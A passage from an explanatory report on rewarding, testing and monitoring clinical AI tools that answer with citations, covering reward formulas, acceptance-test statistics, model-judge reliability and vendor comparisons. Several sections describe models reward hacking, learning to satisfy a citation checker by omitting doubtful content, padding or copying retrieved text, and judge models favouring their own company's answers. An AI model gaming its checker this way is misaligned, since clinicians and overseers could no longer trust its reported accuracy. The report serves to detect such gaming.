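Here T is the number of claims, F is the number that web searches support, and λ and μ are weights. The logarithm makes each extra fact worth less than the one before, and the comparison with the original model is meant to catch irrelevant answers. Across six test sets, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported facts rose by 23%. Chen and colleagues used a faster version of their fact-checking program for training and the original for the final test. They call this only partial evidence against overfitting to the checker.

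A more direct approach is to reward precision and completeness together. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this for notes that a model writes from a doctor-patient conversation. GPT-4o first lists the facts in the conversation. The reward is ten times the F1 score, which combines the note's precision, checked against the conversation, with its recall of the listed facts.

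Precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%, so the model did not gain precision by omitting facts. The gains were modest, and the notes still missed nearly a third of the listed facts. The same evaluator produced both the reward and these scores. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 judged the trained model's notes more complete and concise, but about equally factual.

The conversation contains everything that belongs in the note, but a clinical question doesn't come with a list of what a safe answer needs. Clinicians would have to write these lists for the training questions, or a model would have to draft them from retrieved passages. If a model drafted them, the reward would leave out any warning that the search missed. The reward also needs a separate penalty for omitting critical warnings, because F1 alone does not provide one.

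Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe an open research agent that writes long reports with citations. Its citation reward covers a gap that many checkers leave open: it also examines claims that have no citation. A judge model decides whether such a claim needs one. If it does, the claim scores zero, and if it doesn't, the claim scores 1. A cited claim scores 1 if its sources are relevant and fully support it, two thirds if they support part of it, and zero if they don't support it. The reward combines the average with a check that each citation points to something the agent retrieved:

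citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that exist in the search results

In the invented kidney answer, two of the four claims score 1 and two score 0. All its citations are real, so it earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.70. An answer with real citations but no supported claims would still earn 0.40. For clinical use, the reward should require real citations instead of adding points for them, and partial support should earn nothing.

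The citation reward on its own would favour short answers. *DR Tulu* counters this with a rubric of points the answer should cover, which a model writes from search results and revises during training. The revisions can add penalties for new tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a requirement that each part of an answer be correct and necessary, to stop a model from padding its answers to satisfy a rubric.

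Comparing the two answers from the earlier calculation shows which designs still reward shortening. One has a single accepted claim, and the other has five claims, three of them accepted. In the F1 row, each accepted claim is assumed to cover one of the eight points the kidney answer needs.

| Reward | One claim, accepted | Five claims, three accepted | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score × (1 + checker score) | 0.57 | 0.46 | Short |
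| *DR Tulu* citation reward alone | 1.00 | 0.76 | Short |
| Factual share alone, F ÷ (T + 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| Factual share plus detail | 0.50 + 0.69λ | 0.50 + 1.39λ | Long |
| F1 of precision and completeness | 0.22 | 0.46 | Long |

Jhaveri's team also tried setting the reward to zero whenever F1 was below 0.6, and got similar results in two passes through the data instead of three. Here both answers would get zero, so the model would learn nothing from comparing them. Such a cutoff suits a model that already writes fairly complete answers.

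*DR Tulu*'s citation precision on scientific literature questions rose from 65.3% to 90.5% during reward training, and its citation recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers in training, and a Gemini model scored these tests. The citation reward may have contributed little to the gains. When Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 of 1,300 training steps, average performance was 61.2, compared with 60.6 when they left it on. But both versions had trained with the reward for the first half, and the comparison doesn't report citation scores separately. The finished agent also attached an average of 35.8 citations to each answer on those questions, which would take a clinician more than an hour to check at two minutes per citation.

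### What to request from the training records

When a citation checker has been used to train a model, a high support rate from that checker is weak evidence that the model's answers are well supported. The model may cite better, or it may have learned to write what this checker accepts. Training records can help distinguish these cases, because most of the shortcuts show up in quantities that are easy to count.

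| Measure, at regular points in training | Warning sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Falls while the support rate rises | The model is leaving out anything doubtful |
| Claims per answer | Falls while length stays the same | Vague wording is replacing checkable statements |
| Searches per question, and the share of questions with none | Falls towards zero | The model is answering from memory |
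| Share of claims with each checker label | Nearly all the same | The checker has no effect on training |
| Share of answers in the expected language and format | Falls | The model is writing text that the checker can't read properly |

The developer should record these measures for the answers that users would see, separately for each type of question. An average across all types can hide a sharp drop in the length of dosing answers if reviews of the evidence get longer at the same time. The developer should also record the measures throughout training, not just at the start and end, because a late countermeasure can restore the length of answers without restoring their content.

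If one measure falls, the developer should read some answers before concluding that the model is reward hacking. In *DR Tulu*, output length and the number of searches fell early in training, rose, and fell again after thousands of steps, while performance generally improved. Shao and colleagues think the first fall came from the model dropping unsuccessful habits. Shorter answers are an improvement if they still contain every needed point, so the developer should plot completeness on the same chart as length.

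The developer should also score the same answers with a checker that was not used in training. In *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, Wang, Ma and Ni (2026) trained a small model to find evidence for and against health claims, using Qwen3.5-4B to score the evidence. On one test set, the evidence score rose from 66.8 to 70.5 when Qwen3.5-4B was the judge, and from 64.7 to 69.9 when the judge was GPT-4o, which was not used in training. A gain under Qwen3.5-4B alone would have suggested that the model had learned that judge's preferences.

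Two language models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't replace a sample labelled by clinicians. The sample should mix answers from before and after reward training in random order, without telling the clinicians which are which. If the training checker's scores show a large rise in support but the clinicians' labels show little change, the developer should go back to an earlier version of the model and correct the reward before training further.

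## Running the acceptance test before release

The developer runs an acceptance test to find out whether the finished tool is good enough for clinicians. The test runs a fixed version of the tool on a fixed set of questions and compares the results with pass marks chosen beforehand. It is needed because training records can show that a model has learned to satisfy its checker, but not whether the tool is good enough to release.

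Published studies offer few complete tests to copy. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of healthcare RAG systems dating from January 2024 to May 2026. Their review, in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR), counted what the studies reported:

| What the study reported | Studies |
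|---|---|
| Offline tests only, away from clinical work | 140 of 157 |
| A workflow pilot or user study | 17 of 157 |
| A prospective clinical study | 2 of 157 |
| Real-world deployment or monitoring | 3 of 157 |
| A separate measure of search quality | 47 of 157 |
| Whether the evidence supported the output | 41 of 157 |
| Whether citations were correct | 12 of 157 |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 |
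| A formal safety measure | 45 of 157 |
| Agreement between human graders | 26 of the 94 that used them |
| Any control for bias in a model judge | 15 of the 41 that used one |

Studies also used "grounding", "faithfulness" and "hallucination" for overlapping measures, and a hallucination score could mix unsupported claims with false ones, omissions and overconfidence. Two vendors could report the same hallucination rate but be measuring different things. Zhao, Miao and colleagues counted only what studies described and did not rate their quality. Some teams may have run checks they left out of their papers, but a buyer still can't treat those papers as evidence about citations.

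A developer can run the test in this order:

1. Collect questions that match the intended use.
2. Set the pass marks and the sample size.
3. Freeze the version.
4. Run the questions, then have a checker and clinicians score the answers.
5. Calculate how far the results could be wrong.
6. Write the assurance record and decide whether to release.

The team sets the pass marks before seeing the results because it would otherwise be tempted to choose marks that the tool already meets.

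### Building the question set

The best test questions are ones clinicians have already asked, in a pilot of the tool or in enquiries to a hospital's drug information service. The tester removes anything that identifies a patient but keeps the abbreviations, typing errors and missing details. Questions written from guidelines, like those of Zhang and colleagues, are easier and can't show what a tool does when its search finds nothing.

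The tester then draws questions at random within five groups:

| Group | Why it needs its own result | Where to find questions |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and dosing | A wrong answer can lead straight to a wrong prescription | The question log |
| Recently approved drugs | Caruzzo and colleagues found more misattributed evidence for these drugs | The log, plus questions about drugs approved in the past two years |
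| Conflicting evidence | The tool may report only the passage that ranked highest | Topics on which current guidelines or trials disagree |
| Outside the asker's specialty | The asker is less likely to notice an error | The log, matched with each user's specialty |
| No answer in the literature | An answerable question can't test justified abstention | Questions for which a librarian and two clinicians searched and found nothing |

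A question can fit several groups, so the tester needs a rule for assigning it to one, such as choosing the rarest group that applies. Because rare groups make up more of the test than of real use, the tester should weight each group's result by that group's share of real questions when calculating an overall rate.

Unanswerable questions are hard to produce automatically. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in health conversations, then audited 33 of the shortened prompts. Fourteen were still answerable, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks that didn't call for expressing uncertainty. A cleaner method is to take an answerable question and remove its evidence from a private copy of the index. If the tester removes every passage on the dose of drug A, the invented drug in the kidney case, the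 tool should report that it found no dose.

Clinicians list the points each answer needs to include before anyone sees an answer. Someone outside the development team keeps the questions and checks that neither they nor close copies were in the training data. Once developers have studied a question, it belongs in the practice set.

### Setting pass marks by severity

A failure in a test harms nobody, so the tester has to grade the harm it could have caused. Joint guidance issued in 2025 by the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, offers a precedent. According to Duke-Margolis (2026), it includes unsafe recommendations and near misses among patient safety events.

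| Severity | If a clinician followed the answer | Example from the kidney case | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Death, lasting injury or emergency admission | The answer leaves out the potassium test | Below 1% of answers |
| Moderate | Delayed recovery or extra treatment | The answer stops the antibiotic too early | Below 5% of answers |
| Minor | No change in care | The answer gives the wrong year for a trial | Below 10% of answers |

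These pass marks are illustrative. Each applies to every group separately, with 95% confidence. Zhao, Miao and colleagues list what to evaluate in each setting, but they give no numeric pass marks and say that their list is not a validated checklist. The FDA, EU and UK device rules also leave the numbers to the developer. Before choosing its own marks, a developer should ask its regulator and the relevant specialist societies whether they have agreed on marks for the intended use.

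The pass mark should also depend on how many questions the tool will receive. If clinicians ask it 100,000 dosing questions a month, a 1% rate of serious failures means 1,000 dangerous answers a month. Clinicians would catch some of them, but a developer who expects that much use has a strong reason to aim for 0.1%.

### Freezing the version

The developer records the exact language model, prompts, search settings, ranking model, citation method, checker and display, and keeps a dated copy of the index, because changing any of these can change the answers. Zhao, Miao and colleagues warn that systems that look alike may behave differently because their documents or indexing differ in unreported ways. If another company supplies the language model, the contract should let the developer stay on one version.

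A frozen tool can still give different answers to the same question. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) describes this as a problem for safety assurance methods designed for software that always gives the same output. The tester should therefore ask perhaps 50 of the questions five times each and report how often the severity grade changes. The main count should include only the first answer to each question, because repeats of one question are not independent evidence.

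### Scoring the answers

A checker labels every claim, while clinicians read whole answers to look for serious failures, including omissions. The checker should be one that the developer did not use in training, and preferably from a different company than the model that writes the answers. Afrasyab had models from four companies grade one another and found that, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency, judges tended to favour their own company's model, by about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5. This evidence is weak because there was only one judge per company, but choosing an outside judge takes little extra effort.

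The clinicians who grade the answers should not know which system wrote each one. The tester gives all answers the same layout and mixes in some from an earlier version or another tool. The tester also plants serious errors in a few answers to measure how many the clinicians catch. Two clinicians grade each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. The tester records how often the first two agreed.

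### How many answers are enough

Suppose the clinicians find no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tool whose serious failure rate is at or above the pass mark should have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the pass mark is 1% and the test allows no serious failures, it needs 299 answers, because a tool with a 1% failure rate would pass with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. Passing this test supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For a pass mark of 0.1%, the test needs 2,995 answers. If two clinicians each spend 10 minutes on every answer, the smaller test takes about 100 hours of their combined time and the larger one about 1,000.

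Each group needs its own 299 questions. Splitting 300 questions among five groups leaves 60 in each, and no failures in 60 answers supports only the claim that the group's failure rate is below about 5%.

A good tool can fail this test by chance. A tool with a true serious failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without a serious failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. To make such a result less likely, a developer can plan a larger test from the start, since one failure in 473 answers or two in 628 also supports a rate below 1%. Starting with 299 answers and extending to 473 only after a failure raises the risk of passing a tool with a 1% rate from 5% to about 7.6%, because the tool has two chances to pass.

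Repeated attempts make it more likely that a tool that should fail will pass by chance. If a developer tests ten versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The record should therefore list every attempt, and each new attempt needs new questions.

The calculation also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they caught 85% of the planted errors, a true failure rate of 1% would appear as 0.85%, and the test would need 351 clean answers. A clean result means very little when the judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge for transaction software that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that when such a judge reports no failures, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without separate human labels.

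### Why claims count for less than they seem to

The tester will also want to report the share of claims that have support. Claims in one answer tend to fail together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation that is 0 if claims fail independently and 1 if all the claims in an answer pass or fail together. The effective number of claims is:

number of claims ÷ (1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation)

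With 300 answers, 8 claims in each and a correlation of 0.2, this gives:

2,400 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 2,400 ÷ 2.4 = 1,000

The 2,400 claims carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If 95% of them have support, treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 94.1% to 95.9%, but the correct interval is 93.6% to 96.4%. If the test requires the whole interval to lie above 94%, the incorrect calculation would pass a tool that should fail.

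The 0.2 is an assumption, and a tester can avoid it by resampling. A program draws 300 answers at random from the 300 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculates the support rate across all the claims in the drawn answers. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of these rates form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, also resampled whole papers because the items from one paper were related.

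### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

The checker misses some unsupported claims and flags some sound ones. Its sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of supported claims that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

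Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the checker flags 8% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.96, the true rate is 0.04 ÷ 0.81, or about 4.9%. In 1,000 claims, that works out as follows:

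| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 42 | 7 | 49 |
| Supported | 38 | 913 | 951 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Nearly half the flags are false alarms, so a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate substantially. The corrected rate would be 2.5% if the specificity were 0.94, and 7.2% if it were 0.98. If clinicians labelled 200 supported claims to estimate the specificity and 100 unsupported claims to estimate the sensitivity, then with an effective sample of 1,000 claims, the interval around the corrected rate of 4.9% would run from roughly 1% to 9%. Labelling 1,000 supported claims instead of 200 would narrow it to about 2.4% to 7.5%.

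Clinicians could get a better estimate without the checker by labelling one random claim from each of 300 answers. If they found 15 unsupported, their estimate would be 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%. The correction becomes worthwhile when the developer can reuse a large set of labels over many versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reuse assumes the checker makes the same mistakes on every model's answers. The paper also describes a method that combines the clinicians' labels with the checker's, by taking the clinicians' rate in a labelled sample and adding the checker's rate on all claims minus its rate on that sample.

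The formula becomes unstable when a checker is weak. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6, the denominator is only 0.1, so one extra percentage point of flags changes the estimated rate by ten points. The formula can also give a negative rate, often because the labelled claims differed from those in the test. A checker that does well on established drugs may do badly on new ones, so the tester should measure its errors in each group of questions.

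### How well model judges agree with clinicians

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used a language model to grade medical text. In the 13 studies that reported percentage agreement between the model and experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In the ten that reported Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88.

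A few studies tested tasks closer to checking claims against sources. One study in the review found 89% agreement over 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays. Physicians agreed with the judge about as often in the MedAgent-R1 study. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.81 to 0.86 between their judge and two human annotators, but they tested only 70 pairs of claims and quotations. The annotators also may not have been clinicians.

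When errors are rare, even a useless checker can have high agreement. The checker in the 1,000-claim example agrees with the correct labels on 955 claims (kappa about 0.63), while one that never flagged anything would agree on 951 (kappa zero). A buyer should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity.

Agreement also depends on whose opinion counts as correct. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time. In another, a judge's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when it validated altered medical concepts. A checker that does well on ordinary claims may therefore do badly on planted errors.

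Several studies found that model judges are more lenient than clinicians. In a blinded sample of 50 answers, Afrasyab had four model judges decide whether a model had responded appropriately to missing information. The judges approved between 66% and 84% of the answers, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the clinicians differed by 18 percentage points.

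*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested models in simulated emergency consultations. Two physicians and a panel of three model judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had given in to the patient (kappa about 0.94 to 0.96). But the panel found an appropriate refusal in 55.8% of conversations, while the physicians found one in 49.5% and 44.2%. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared a panel of models with human raters on responses to users with signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 on individual criteria. A developer should therefore validate a model judge separately on each criterion, namely support, subject, strength and omission.

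The size and rules of the validation also matter. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) compared model and clinician scores on 30 assessments and counted scores within two points of each other as agreement. Its agreement statistics do not account for repeated cases or clinicians. Thirty assessments are too few to establish the error rates that the correction formula requires.

### An example of an assurance record

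The assurance record summarizes the results on one page so that the person who approves the release can see what the team tested and what it still doesn't know. This example covers an invented tool that gives physicians and pharmacists in outpatient clinics evidence on drug choice and dosing in adults. The results are also invented, the pass marks are illustrative, and the limits are 95% confidence limits.

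| Requirement | Measure | Pass mark | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are safe to follow | Serious failures in dosing answers | Upper limit below 1% | Met: 0 of 360, limit just under 1% after allowing for graders who caught 85% of planted errors | All questions came from one hospital |
| Claims have support | Unsupported claims, corrected for checker error | Upper limit below 5% | **Not met:** 4.9%, interval 1% to 9% | Specificity rests on 200 labels |
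| Citations concern the right drug, disease and patient | Mismatches, one citation per answer | Upper limit below 2% | Met: 1 of 300, limit 1.6% | Graders did not compare study outcomes |
| The tool admits missing evidence | Unanswerable questions on which it did so | Lower limit above 90% | Met: 285 of 300, limit 92% | The librarian may have missed a paper |
| The tool rarely declines needlessly | Answerable questions it declined | Upper limit below 10% | Met: 18 of 300, limit 9% | Harder questions may bring more refusals |
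| Answers are short enough to check | First screens within the length band, allowing overruns for warnings | Lower limit above 90% | Met: 291 of 300, limit 94% | Nobody timed clinicians reading them |
| Clinicians notice wrong citations | Planted errors caught in a usability study | Lower limit above 80% | **Not run** | Whether users would catch what the tests missed |

The developer should not release this version. The estimate of 4.9% is below the 5% threshold, but the true rate could be nearly twice as high. Labelling 1,000 supported claims would still leave an upper limit of about 7.5% on the true rate. Cutting the true rate to 2% without more labels would leave a limit of about 5.7%. If the developer did both, the limit would fall to about 4.3% and the tool would pass.

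### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assurance record supplies evidence, and the safety case has to include the reasons that evidence is enough. For this tool, it would have to cover why the 1% mark is justified at the expected number of questions, why one hospital's questions represent those asked at other clinics, and what protects a patient when the tool is wrong. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes that a safety case cover the whole system in its context and address issues such as privacy and equity alongside safety.

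England's health service already requires something similar. Manufacturers of health IT must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A parallel standard covers the organisations that use the software. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* says the manufacturer must give those organisations its safety case report, so an English hospital can ask for one before buying. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* also calls for a hazard log that tracks each hazard from discovery to monitoring. But NHS England acknowledges that the current standards don't adequately address AI. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to its *Clinical Risk Management*.

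The main objection is that a safety case can become paperwork. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, calls this "paper safety" and describes how outside contractors prepared the safety case without involving the crews and engineers who used the aircraft. It left 40% of the risks without a proper remedy, including the one that caused the fire.

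Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is also thin. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool for regulators. The engineer Nancy Leveson has written that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison can't show whether safety cases work, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation.

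Even when the law requires safety work, organisations may not do it. Researchers quoted in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* conclude that NHS organisations in England are "systematically failing to comply" with digital safety standards. Their survey did not cover general practice, where many dosing questions arise.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them to think. He recommends calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the organisation write its own with the people who operate the equipment, which for a clinical tool includes pharmacists and doctors. He also cites safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning about the "apologetic safety case", which admits that something doesn't work as intended and then explains why that is acceptable. For example, a developer whose tool missed its target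 for unsupported claims might argue that doctors check the references anyway, but have no evidence because nobody ran the usability study. A reviewer who did not build the tool should have the authority to reject that argument and stop the release.

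## Judging and monitoring a tool already in use

A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't see its training records, the reward used to train it or the index it searches, so the hospital has to rely on published studies, the vendor's disclosures and its own tests. The published studies differ on which products are best, and none checked whether each citation supports the claim beside it.

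### Two comparisons with opposite results

In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* in Nature Medicine. According to TechTarget, they compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. They tested all five on 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA (which imitates the US medical licensing examination), 500 items from HealthBench, and 100 real questions from physicians.

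| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Twelve clinicians graded the answers to the 100 real questions for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The general models scored highest, and the two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary in Google Search.

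Some of the score gaps are too small to matter. Claude leads OpenEvidence on MedQA by three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance, while Gemini leads by 39. The researchers also wrote that clinical tools are "likely safe for routine use", but 100 questions are too few to establish that. Even 100 answers without a serious failure would support only the conclusion that the serious failure rate is below about 3%.

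Both companies criticised the study. JMIR reports that OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and "irredeemable methodological flaws", and asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes one of OpenEvidence's specific objections, that a model may have seen the test questions in training (contamination). This objection is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench, which are public, but much weaker for the 100 real questions, which NYU physicians had typed into their hospital's internal version of GPT, according to a news story circulated by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026).

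Later the same month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. The researchers took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, reworded them slightly, and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Then 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty, again without knowing which system had produced each answer. The main score was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

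OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the participating physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and the statistician did not know which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers for accuracy, but by a smaller margin than account holders (22.6 points versus 33.8).

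Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement, including the number of graders and whether their specialties matched the questions. The source of the questions may matter most. In each study, the kind of tool that did better was the one the physicians had been using when they asked the questions, and people may ask a chatbot and a literature tool different things. How researchers accessed the product may also matter. The Nature Medicine team typed in every question, while Feng and colleagues used an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly. A hospital should therefore test the tool with its own clinicians' questions, entered through the same screen the clinicians will use.

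Neither result shows whether the citations are sound. Feng and colleagues asked graders which answer had better sources and was easier to verify, but these ratings describe how trustworthy an answer looked. Two thirds of the graders saw the text without its citations, and the median comparison took 127 seconds, too little time to read two answers and open their references. Graders also agreed about verifiability barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.09).

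### Measuring possible harm

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025 preprint, expanded in 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues examined what could happen to a patient if a doctor followed an answer as written. (This is a different team from the one behind SourceCheckup.) They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, then made ten variations of each case that should not change the advice.

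For these cases, they listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the next dose and refer her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to give the dose more slowly, with extra medication. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

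The rate of cases with a severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 general and medical models and four RAG tools made for clinicians. Omissions made up more than 80% of these errors. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates and did not differ significantly from one another. A buyer should check whether its product was one of the four.

The omission figure may be somewhat too high. The grading program often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. This strictness probably doesn't explain most of the result, because the program agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Wu and colleagues also tested some products by hand, and these scored lower than they had through an API. The two sets of tests were run on different dates, but the gap is another reason to test the version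 that clinicians see.

The same paper includes a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But physicians often left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had given them, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Clinicians can leave a tool's warning out of their plans, so a hospital should check how they use the answers as well as the answers themselves. The study scored only written plans and did not track patient outcomes.

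When the benchmark allowed physicians to use any resource, they used OpenEvidence's product in 22.3% of responses and all other external chatbots combined in 19.8%, a difference of about five responses out of 202. In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) calls this a sign of trust, but advises readers to take the benchmark "with a grain of salt" because it is not peer reviewed. Popularity is also a poor measure of accuracy, since doctors can only react to the errors they notice.

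### Performance outside the United States

Benjamin, Masters and colleagues tested OpenEvidence in six countries in June and July 2025 (*Promise or Precaution*, 2026). Eleven clinicians entered ten invented cases, each beginning with the user's hospital and country. In 80 evaluations, they rated 88% of answers as completely or almost entirely accurate and 73% as extremely or quite comprehensive.

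Most references came from the United States. Answers to searches from Kenya did not mention malaria as a possible cause of a child's fever, and a Canadian search on a suspected heart attack did not cite the Canadian guideline. Librarians had advised users abroad to state their country, but in this study that was not enough.

The study is too small to measure how often this happens. The clinicians wrote the paper themselves and knew which product they were rating. They were a convenience sample, and four of the eight outside the US worked in Taiwan. Nobody repeated a question to see how much the answers varied. Some medians and p-values in the text differ from those in the paper's table. The product has changed since then, so it is best to test for the malaria omission again. A hospital can run a similar test in an afternoon with ten conditions that its own region treats differently.

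### A perfect examination score

Bruce (2026) reported in Becker's Hospital Review (*OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*) that OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA in September 2026. The score shows that the model can choose the right option in an exam question, but not how well it finds a source, represents its content or includes a warning, because a multiple-choice answer requires none of these.

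In the invented kidney case, a model that picked "250 mg twice a day" from a list would get full marks without mentioning potassium. MedAgent-R1's experiments showed that examination accuracy can rise while citations get worse. OpenEvidence's own objection about contamination also applies, unless the company can show that it kept the test questions out of Darwin's training. A buyer should also ask whether Darwin is the model that will answer its clinicians.

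This table compares the evidence with the three requirements for a clinical tool.

| Evidence | Every claim has support, or the tool declines | Each citation supports its claim | Short enough to check, with nothing vital missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Medicine comparison | Not measured: clinicians graded correctness | Not measured | Partly: completeness and clarity |
| Feng and colleagues | Not measured: physicians compared accuracy | Not measured: impressions of the sources only | Partly: completeness, and the effect of length on ratings |
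| NOHARM | Not measured: graders scored harm | Not measured | Omissions measured by severity; time to check not measured |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Not measured: authors rated accuracy | Partly: whether references suited the case and the region | Partly: comprehensiveness and efficiency |
| MedQA score | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The first two columns are nearly empty, so the hospital has to fill them itself. It can run a smaller version of the developer's acceptance test before signing, and then keep checking the tool for as long as clinicians use it.

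### The weekly check

Every week, the hospital draws a random sample of real answers, removes patient details and splits the answers into claims. About 63 answers with eight claims each give roughly 500 claims. An entailment checker compares each claim with its cited passage, and a pharmacist or librarian reads every claim that it flags, plus a few that it doesn't.

As in the acceptance test, the checker should come from a different company than the answering model. When Feng and colleagues had three language models repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 noticeably favoured its own answers. Combining the three models' judgments didn't help, since the joint rankings were almost uncorrelated with the physicians' rankings (average correlation −0.07).

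The unsupported rate can also fall because the tool leaves more out, as some models learned to do in training, so the hospital should record four other numbers beside it:

- Claims per answer.
- Length of the first screen and of the whole answer, separately for dosing questions.
- Refusals. A sudden rise may mean that part of the index has stopped working, and a sudden fall may mean that a new model guesses more.
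- Searches per question, and the share of answers written without one. The vendor has to supply these.

Many hospitals won't have the logs for this, particularly when clinicians sign up individually for a free product. These hospitals can instead ask the tool the same 60 questions every week and save the answers. The saved answers show changes in the product but not in what clinicians ask. Hospitals should also replace some questions regularly, in case the vendor tunes the tool to them.

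### Setting the alarm

Suppose the first few months establish a baseline of 2% unsupported claims, confirmed by a human reader. In a weekly sample of 500 claims, the hospital expects 10. It sets the alarm at 20 or more. If claims fail independently, the alarm will behave as follows:

| True unsupported rate | Expected in 500 claims | Chance of 20 or more in a week |
|---|---|---|
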